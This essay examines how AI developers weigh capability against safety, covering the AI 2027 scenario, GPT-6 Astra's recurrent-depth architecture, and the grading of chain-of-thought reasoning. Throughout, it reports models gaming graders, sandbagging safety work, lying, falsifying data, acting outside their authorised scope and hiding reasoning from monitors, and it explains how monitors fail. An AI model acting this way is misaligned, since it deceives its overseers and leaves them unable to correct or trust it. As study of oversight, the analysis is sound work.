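# Capability or safety: how AI developers have resolved design choices under pressure

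## The choice between a faster design and a safer one

Companies that build large AI systems often have to choose between two designs, or between two ways of handling the same design. One option is more capable, cheaper or ready sooner, while the other is easier to inspect or gives the company better grounds to expect that the system will behave. Engineers face this choice when they pick an architecture, managers when they decide how long to test, and executives when they decide whether to release. It is most acute for frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. It is an open question how developers have settled such choices in practice, and whether they reliably take the safer option when that means giving up capability, money or time.

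Suppose a company has trained two versions of a model. The first works through a problem in written English before it answers, and an engineer can read every step. The second solves harder problems, but does part of that work in long lists of numbers that nobody knows how to read. If the second version has learned to cheat, the engineer may find out only from what it does. The company can sell the stronger model or stay with the readable one. Real developers face versions of this choice. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, runs some of its internal steps more than once before it produces text.

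### How a model reasons, and what people can read of it

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into vectors, which are lists of thousands of numbers, and runs them through a stack of layers. Each layer does some computation and passes the result to the next. The top layer predicts the next token, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a modern frontier model has around 100 layers, which limits how many computations the model can do in sequence before it produces a token.

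A chain of thought gets round that limit. The model writes its intermediate results down as text and reads them back in, so it gets another pass through all its layers as many times as the problem needs. Developers took up the method in 2024 because it made models better at hard problems. Readable reasoning was a side effect, but a very useful one, because an overseer, or a weaker model working for the overseer, can search the text for signs of misbehaviour.

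Text also carries little information per step. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by five writers that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives the arithmetic. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, roughly as much as a single number in the vector, which holds thousands of numbers. A model that fed the vector itself back to its lower layers could pass along perhaps 1,000 times as much information per step. Developers have still stayed with text for practical reasons. When a model learns from existing text, the computer already has every token of a sentence and can train on all of them in parallel. If vectors are fed back, each step has to wait for the one before. Models also learn how to reason in words from human writing, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and no comparable stock of examples exists for reasoning in vectors.

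After a model has learned from text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. They set it tasks, score its outputs and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can reward tricks that earn the score without doing the task. AI Futures Project cites a case in which OpenAI researchers caught a model gaming its grader, in part because it had written "let's hack" in its chain of thought. If the model had done that reasoning in vectors instead of text, the researchers would not have seen that phrase.

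The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing the safer option. For the company with two versions of a model, the tax includes every problem that only the unreadable version can solve.

### The decision in AI 2027

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. In March 2027 OpenBrain adds vector-based reasoning and memory, called "neuralese", to its model's chain of thought. The scenario presents this as an engineering breakthrough and describes no debate over safety. With the resulting model, Agent-3, the company's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI.

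By September a successor, Agent-4, reasons in vectors that even Agent-3, its assigned monitor, cannot follow. Adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), as if it had been putting effort into doing that work badly. Probes of its internal activity also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The argument against this is that the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The story then branches depending on how the committee votes.

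In one ending of AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after its researchers catch it lying, and builds Safer-1, which goes back to reasoning in English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned because its training has hardly changed, but people can now see what is wrong with it and use that to design better training. OpenBrain spends October training a weaker model than it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up. Safer-2, in January 2028, roughly matches the October version of Agent-4, so the return to readable reasoning has set OpenBrain back about three months.

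This ending depends on several things going right. The English reasoning must reflect what the model is really computing, and a model that reasons in English must be strong enough to do useful research. A team that can read alignment failures in that reasoning must be able to solve alignment within months. OpenBrain also needs help to make up for its lost lead, so the President makes trailing American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The readable design is still temporary, because Safer-3 returns to an architecture like Agent-4's, which Safer-2 can follow but people cannot.

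In the other ending of AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the model's written rules and retrains it a little, and the warning signs disappear but the problem remains. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself. This ending assumes that the warning signs were genuine and that a quick fix can remove them without fixing the underlying problem. If they had been false alarms, which the less worried researchers in the story thought possible, keeping Agent-4 would have preserved OpenBrain's lead without reducing safety.

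The writers finished the race ending first because they found it more plausible, then added the slowdown ending to show how people might stay in control from the same starting point. They recommend neither ending as a plan, but they think the vote to slow down is the better choice. By July 2026 the group was proposing a more drastic step, delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The writers also allowed that the first systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English, which would make the story more hopeful. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a company called Elaris Labs experiments with unreadable reasoning and finds that it makes cheating harder to catch. To protect its reputation for reliability, the company works on a more efficient chain of thought instead.

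A LessWrong post, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, argues that models reasoning in text are unlikely to become superhuman coders, extrapolating from benchmark results up to October 2025 and the limited supply of training text. If that is right, OpenBrain would have to invent a third architecture, both readable and capable, rather than simply go back to models that reason in English.

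### AI research by AI in 2026

The post expected progress to slow, but at Anthropic it has sped up, largely because AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, although people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic credits its model Claude with leading 26% of its research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an independent safety research organisation, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's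 models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, and its range for the overall figure is 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. On the central figures, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (80% of the extra 0.9), which is less than a doubling, though the range allows for one. At that speed a company has less time to check each model before it starts helping to build the next. The readable reasoning the company would check is also becoming less dependable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details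 how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

### Five facts for judging a case

To judge how a developer made such a choice, readers need to know what the options were, what the developer would have given up by choosing the safer one, what it knew at the time, which option it chose, and whether it later reversed the decision.

Developers rarely have only two options. In *AI 2027*, the chief executive offers a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. This looks a lot like what happens in the race ending, although it sounds like a middle course. A safer option counts only if the developer could have taken it at the time, so a company that had no readable model strong enough to be useful did not reject one.

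The effect of a safety restriction on a company's training is hard to measure, because the company can move resources from the restricted project to others. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power Astra had lost, so the total OpenAI measured hardly changed.

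Evidence of what a developer knew has to date from the time of the decision, because hindsight makes every warning look clear. A company that took a risk nobody had noticed is in a different position from one that overruled its own safety team. OpenBrain's managers had a memo at the time, but it contained no proof, and a fair judgement has to consider both facts.

Here, "choice" means what the company did, which can differ from what it announced. In the race ending, for example, OpenBrain officially says it has added safeguards. When a company reverses a choice, the date and the trigger matter as much as the reversal itself. OpenBrain reverses its March decision only in October, after a leak to the *New York Times*. A company that changes course before any harm or publicity shows more commitment to safety than one that does so under pressure.

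### What the record leaves out

Outsiders seldom see these decisions being made. They tend to learn about risky choices when something fails or an insider speaks out, and about cautious ones when the company announces them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported in a post that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Within days of that post, Kahn notes, evidence emerged that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident it had not disclosed.

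Many decisions of either kind leave no public record. Nobody has reason to investigate a shortcut that happened to do no harm, and engineers can drop a risky design without announcing it. The share of known cases in which a developer took the safer option is therefore a poor estimate of the true share, and it's hard to say whether it is too high or too low. Unreleased models illustrate the difficulty. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026, and of another from 2022. A company may hold a model back out of caution, because it is too expensive to run, or because it is more useful in-house, and outsiders can't tell these reasons apart.

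Published figures can be hard to check too. Claude agents identified and rated the roughly 15,000 tasks behind Anthropic's 26%, as Vlădescu (2026) explains in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante*. Anthropic has also set a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it judged that its models had not reached this threshold, Rodriguez reports. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's later report to mean that Anthropic had probably passed it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers cannot tell whether the August judgement was wrong when Anthropic made it.

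People also disagree about which option is safer. A developer that adds hidden computation by reusing layers can tell its critics that a taller stack of layers would hide just as much. Pachocki holds that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this circular because it makes more powerful AI the remedy for powerful AI. But Pachocki also wants companies to slow down until safety research catches up. Others argue that a careful company that slows down will lose its lead to a careless one. If they're right, a company that slows down alone could leave everyone worse off.

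Anthropic's redactions raise the same difficulty. The company told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The motive could be caution about a race or protection of trade secrets, and it may well be both. Either way, METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

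## Repeated hidden computation in GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders have even less evidence about how a company has built a model. On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, an architecture that runs some layers more than once before producing the next piece of text. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Jakub Pachocki responded for OpenAI but did not deny the report, as Hashim notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's response. Astra very probably repeats layers, but OpenAI did not say how many or how often.

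### How recurrent depth works

A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, runs its lowest layers once, as an ordinary model does, and then runs a middle block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input. The top layers then turn the block's final output into the next token. The model produces no text between repeats, so an overseer doesn't see the intermediate results.

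For example, a model with 100 layers might run its middle 40 three times. Each token would then pass through 30 layers at the bottom, 40 × 3 = 120 in the loop and 30 at the top. The model would do 180 layers of computation before producing the next token, while storing only 100 layers.

The direct saving is in memory. A layer consists of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which must be kept in fast memory on expensive chips while the model runs. If all layers are the same size, the looped model needs 44% less memory for its weights than an ordinary model with 180 layers. It uses as much computation per token as the 180-layer model, and 1.8 times as much as a 100-layer model without loops.

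A company can offset the extra computation if the model writes less, because every token of reasoning requires a full pass through the stack. A looped model that needs 500 tokens for a problem does 500 × 180 = 90,000 layer computations, while an unlooped one that needs 1,000 tokens does 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. Looping reduces the computation per answer when the reasoning is less than about 56% of its old length, and the saving grows as the readable reasoning shrinks. Hashim describes the commercial appeal as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

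Looping is also a much easier change for developers than full neuralese. Feeding vectors back from one token to the next prevents training on all the tokens in parallel, which has kept developers from doing it. Looping repeats layers within a single token's pass, so developers can still train in parallel, as if the model had more layers.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues tried the method on a language model of useful size in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (February 2025). The model had 3.5 billion weights and only eight distinct layers. It ran four of those layers an average of 32 times in training, for a depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The researchers varied the number of repeats during training, so users could increase it later without retraining the model, and scores on reasoning tests rose with more repeats.

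### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the longest run of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through readable text. If each layer counts as one step, the depth is 100 for the 100-layer model without loops and 180 for the version that runs its middle 40 layers three times. Longer texts do not increase this depth, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which an overseer can read.

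If a 100-layer model reasons in full neuralese and feeds its vector back 1,000 times before it writes anything, its opaque serial depth is 100,000. A looped model with three repeats is therefore far closer to an ordinary model than to Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Pachocki relies on this to defend Astra, writing that the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4." GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could do little in one pass. Hashim points out that a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning.

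The ratio is hard to use, however. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so outsiders cannot convert "a factor of two" into a number of layers. GPT-4 is also an old model to compare against. Engineers monitoring Astra would want to know how much deeper it is than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the existing monitors worked on Sol. The technique also does not limit a company to a factor of two. With 60 ordinary layers and a block of 40 layers repeated *r* times, the depth is 60 + 40*r*. Ten repeats give a depth of 460 without any extra weights to store.

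Hashim reports that some researchers think a company that gives up any monitorability for performance is "crossing the Rubicon", and that the field needs a norm against ever doing so. Outsiders can police a flat ban more easily than a ratio whose terms only the company knows. But a flat ban is hard to define, because better training on text and adding layers also increase what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and few people would ask developers to give up both.

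### What OpenAI knew when it chose

Fourteen months earlier, in July 2025, researchers from several laboratories had described readable reasoning as a unique but fragile opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They acknowledged that an overseer who reads the reasoning will still miss some misbehaviour. Because the opportunity may be fragile, they recommended that frontier developers consider how their development decisions affect it, and the choice of architecture is one of those decisions.

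*Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, including Pachocki and several of his OpenAI colleagues. Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who were among the most alarmed by the news about Astra, are also authors. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper but did not co-write it. Everyone signed as an individual, so the recommendation never bound OpenAI, but Pachocki, its chief scientist, must have known about the concern.

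In the months that followed, OpenAI's own research gave it grounds for confidence. In December 2025 it reported that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable and that reinforcement learning, at the scale of the time, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. In March 2026 it began to measure CoT controllability, which is how well a model can change its chain of thought when told to. Developers want this to be low, because a model that can control its chain of thought can also leave things out of it. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking did so as instructed in 0.3% of cases at a length of 10,000 characters. One model, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it repeatedly, noted the mistake and then used it four more times. OpenAI concluded that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor but warned that this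 might not last, and the results were little evidence of how a new architecture would behave.

OpenAI also had an option that would have made the model's reasoning more readable. It had found in the December work that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing for each answer. Nobody outside the company knows how much more computing this option would have required for Astra.

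OpenAI had to decide on Astra's architecture before training the model. At that point it had the warning and some encouraging results from earlier models, but no measurements of Astra itself. It had those measurements by the time it released the model.

### What the tests of Astra showed

Controllability was much higher in Astra than in earlier models. The test pairs an exam question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lower case, and measures how often the model complies. Long chains of reasoning are harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

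In one example, the testers asked a trivia question about an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about something else. Sol named a candidate in its reasoning anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Recalling a name takes little step-by-step work, so Astra could do it in a single pass without using its chain of thought.

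OpenAI also measured monitorability, or how reliably an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. It gave a second model, the monitor, a record of what Astra did and asked, for example, whether Astra had cheated on a coding task or changed its answer because of a planted hint. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

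The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths, both when it was given only the chain of thought and when it was also given the actions. It did better on Astra when it was given only the actions, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

Most of the loss came from Astra writing shorter chains than Sol, and more often writing an empty or nearly empty one. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the gap disappeared. In a few tests it remained even for long chains. In those tests, a change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. This failure is worse because longer chains don't fix it.

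No-CoT capability, what a model can solve without writing any reasoning down, also rose steeply. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, it could still do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room for working in the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured this with mathematics problems. Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models the institute had tested before, the limit was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. That is nearly a sevenfold rise, and OpenAI's card mentions an AISI estimate of about tenfold. Both figures in minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are for people. If Astra's training data included some of the problems or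 close variants, it could have recalled the answers, and 40 minutes would be too high.

This result matters more than the controllability score because it bears on OpenAI's argument that the danger is limited. The company found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI argues that when a task requires more thinking than Astra can do in one pass, the reasoning is visible in its written output, so the risk should be confined to tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. But the range of such tasks has grown. Testers also found that Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when told to do so.

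One later experiment casts doubt on whether reading the reasoning always helps. In a security simulation, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor from November, check records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have led the monitor to dismiss violations, or models of one family may share blind spots. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the drop in detection. It had also asked AISI, for a time, to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI complained that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. This is a single result, and in OpenAI's larger set of tests, monitors that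 read the reasoning do much better on average than monitors that see only actions.

### Better behaviour as the argument for release

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation built from 54,218 of OpenAI's own past coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at the second-highest severity, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI modelled another test on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In that test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave the models a simulated research task with a motive to falsify data labels. Sol falsified them in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

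These are big improvements, but a model that detects a test may behave well for that reason. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this correction misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and Astra writes down less than Sol. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and therefore judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

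The number of flags also depends on the monitor, which OpenAI had found to be less reliable on Astra even when it could see the full record. This is probably a modest problem for the severe cases, such as deleting someone's data or switching off a safeguard, because they show up in the model's actions, and monitors that see only actions did no worse on Astra. Quiet misconduct, such as deliberately doing safety research badly, involves actions that look much like honest mistakes, so a fall in flags is much weaker evidence that this kind of misconduct has become rarer.

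In its own tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, however, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

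A developer relies on monitoring to find out whether a model is aligned, so better alignment does not simply make up for weaker monitoring. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the ability to check alignment methods empirically is at present "arguably even more important than the alignment techniques themselves." By that standard, the card's case for release is weaker than it looks, because the evidence that alignment improved is less dependable than the same evidence would have been for Sol.

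For extra protection, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, an extension it says takes significant computing power. It also said it had no plans to offer customers a mode with the reasoning switched off.

### Whether the architecture is to blame

Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Red Alert* (2026) that OpenAI was about to cross a red line just after an incident that better monitoring might have prevented. Both assumed that recurrent depth makes a model harder to monitor. OpenAI disputes that the architecture had this effect.

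OpenAI's denial is narrow. In the system card, it wrote that it was quite confident the changes in chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability were "not differentially due to any architectural changes". In his essay, Pachocki gave three reasons why the company is less able to rely on the chain of thought, none of them architectural. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs its rule against grading the reasoning. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text, has made models much smarter without any written reasoning.

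The evidence on controllability mostly favours OpenAI. The company found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. A model's architecture stays the same during that stage, so the training must have contributed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026, supports this. It identifies reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models as factors that can raise controllability. According to The Decoder, however, the March research had found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. New training tasks or data could explain why Astra's controllability rose instead, or a looped model may learn this kind of control more easily.

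In the November study OpenAI reports that "some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning", as does lower perplexity, meaning that the model predicts text more accurately. In September Pachocki had credited the whole gain in unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, but the study, which he co-wrote, adds architecture as a second cause. The summary does not name recurrent depth or divide the effect between the two causes. Recurrent depth is an obvious candidate, though, because it lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything. The Russian business magazine Инк, which summarised the study, adds that the wish to cut computing costs also makes models less transparent.

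OpenAI's two findings are connected, which weakens the denial further. The company reported in the system card that controllability rose together with no-CoT capability. It also traced most of the loss of monitorability to short and empty chains, and suggested that Astra has less need to put its reasoning into words. A model with less need to do so can leave its chain of thought short or fill it with whatever the user asks for. If recurrent depth increased what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, it probably made the model harder to monitor in this way, even if it had no direct effect on controllability.

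AISI's results allow a rough outside check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute had predicted this weakening in May, without knowing of Astra. The paper also reported that recent models were getting better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was also harder to monitor than earlier models in one of the tests. If Mythos 5.2 has an ordinary architecture, recurrent depth cannot be the only cause of the decline in monitorability.

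The institute's no-CoT figures are harder to explain by a gradual gain in intelligence, because they jumped from six minutes to 40. A change of design would explain the jump well, but so would an unusually large improvement in pretraining, and Astra may have had both. OpenAI could separate the two effects by training otherwise identical models with and without loops. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the most reasonable interpretation is that better pretraining and recurrent depth both raised Astra's no-CoT capability, in unknown proportions, while its controllability came mainly from later training.

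Even if Pachocki is right that Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, its unwritten reasoning far exceeds that of every model AISI had tested before. Depth limits how many steps a model can take in one pass but is a poor guide to how much it does in each step, so a promise about depth alone would not keep a model's reasoning readable.

OpenAI concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales towards more intelligent systems. The evidence still points that way, but there are reasons to be less alarmed. The properties in the November study are indirect measures, which OpenAI itself calls imperfect. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping a monitor. AISI tested what models do under explicit instruction and gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary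 use.

### A limit without a number

In the system card, OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that alignment carries over to new situations. It did not say where the limit is or how it would measure how close it was to reaching it. It listed remedies it was investigating, including ways to reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs and monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, but did not mention giving up any feature of the architecture. Pachocki wrote of wanting to better understand how monitorability depends on the "forms of test-time compute the model uses", which could include recurrent depth, although he did not name it.

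In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at escaping CoT monitoring in some tests. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, so being able to check its work matters more. thezvi sees no sign of a plan to fix the problem. That is a little unfair given the research OpenAI had listed in September, but none of that research had stopped the decline in monitorability by November. He accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI had not put a number on its limit, so outsiders could not tell whether the new model had come close to it.

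On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, and that one claim it will test is that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls would be detectable. The assessors can see source code when an evaluation needs it, so people outside OpenAI may for the first time be able to examine how Astra's layers run and how that affects its reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

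AISI wants rules that apply to every developer. According to Инк, its leaders told the British prime minister in a letter on November 30 that they would present draft standards within weeks, including some for monitoring frontier models. The standards would be voluntary. For now, developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within that limit.

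## Whether to grade a model's written reasoning during training

Developers can also lose readable reasoning through what they reward, even without changing the architecture. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another model that reads a record of the attempt. The developer has to decide whether that record includes the chain of thought.

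Grading the reasoning lets a developer reward valid steps and a tidy style, and punish offensive remarks or plans to cheat. It also lets the developer train models on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because a grader may be able to judge the method when it can't judge the result. Graded reasoning is also easier to show to customers, since ungraded reasoning may be rambling or alarming.

The drawback is that grading rewards reasoning that looks acceptable. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point when a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Honest work passes 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average. A trick that always fools the tests earns 1 − 1 = 0 points if the model writes down the plan and 1 point if it doesn't, so training pushes the model towards cheating without writing down the plan. Without the penalty, cheating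 earns 1 point either way. The model still learns to cheat, but it gains nothing by hiding the plan, and engineers who read the plan can repair the tests.

### The experiment behind the rule

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which they penalised a model during training whenever a second model, reading its reasoning, caught it misbehaving. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

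*Chain of Thought Monitorability* cites Baker's study for the claim that a monitor that can read a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that sees only its actions. The resulting rule is to use the reasoning to detect misbehaviour but not to calculate the reward. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which people aren't punished for.

Baker's experiment is a strong test of direct punishment, but it does not show at what point weaker pressure makes a model's reasoning misleading, or whether other kinds of grading have the same effect.

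Later studies give some reason to distrust graders. In one common test, researchers plant a cue in a question, such as a hint at an answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue's influence. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Chua and Evans in which training with graders that judged the whole chain of thought favoured responses that hid this influence. Models trained on outcomes alone did better on the test, though the survey calls the test a narrow measure. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), researchers used GPT-4o-mini to grade the reasoning of a small model, which often began thinking out loud in an informal style. They suspect the grader rewarded self-questioning as if it were care. Their alternative, a program that checks the factual claims in each step, avoided the problem and saved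 time, since the model grader had added about 25% to training time.

The best evidence for grading also comes from small models. When *GRACE* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on its answers alone, its answers improved but its score for faithful reasoning fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for each faithful step improved both. But "faithful" here means that a step agrees with the documents the model was given. A model can meet that standard and still leave out why it acted as it did. In contrast to *GRACE*, *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that giving equal weight to correct answers and faithful reasoning often made a model worse at both than before training.

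Leaving the reasoning ungraded does not guarantee that it is informative either. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model rewarded only for its answers may write steps that nobody can check, or that play little part in producing the answer. Misleading reasoning can appear even when training has not touched the reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained a model on subtly harmful medical advice with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, the model still gave harmful answers, and often justified them in harmless-sounding terms that a monitor missed. The effect was much weaker in a smaller model.

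On this evidence, the rule against grading reasoning is sound when the grader looks for bad intent, because a model can satisfy the grader by leaving that intent out of what it writes. The rule is less clearly right when a program checks facts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* allows for exceptions, and suggests that a developer might reasonably accept slightly less monitorable reasoning if grading made a model dramatically better aligned.

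### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

OpenAI had adopted the rule before Baker's experiment. In September 2024 it released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users only a model-written summary of the reasoning. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs of behavior such as manipulation, which would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered. It therefore could not "train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also did not want users to see reasoning that had not been trained to be presentable, so it showed them the summary instead.

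The company also listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it weighed in deciding to hide o1's reasoning, along with user experience and the option of monitoring. It did not elaborate, but the obvious concern is that a rival could train its own model on the reasoning if it could read it. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers who build on o1 pay for reasoning tokens they cannot see.

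OpenAI made two separate decisions, to leave the reasoning ungraded and to hide it. Leaving it ungraded was the safer option, but it meant giving up direct control over text that might embarrass the company. OpenAI could have left the reasoning ungraded and still published it. Other developers published theirs, and in its December 2025 study OpenAI could test Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking because both gave access to the full chain of thought, but outsiders could not test o1 this way.

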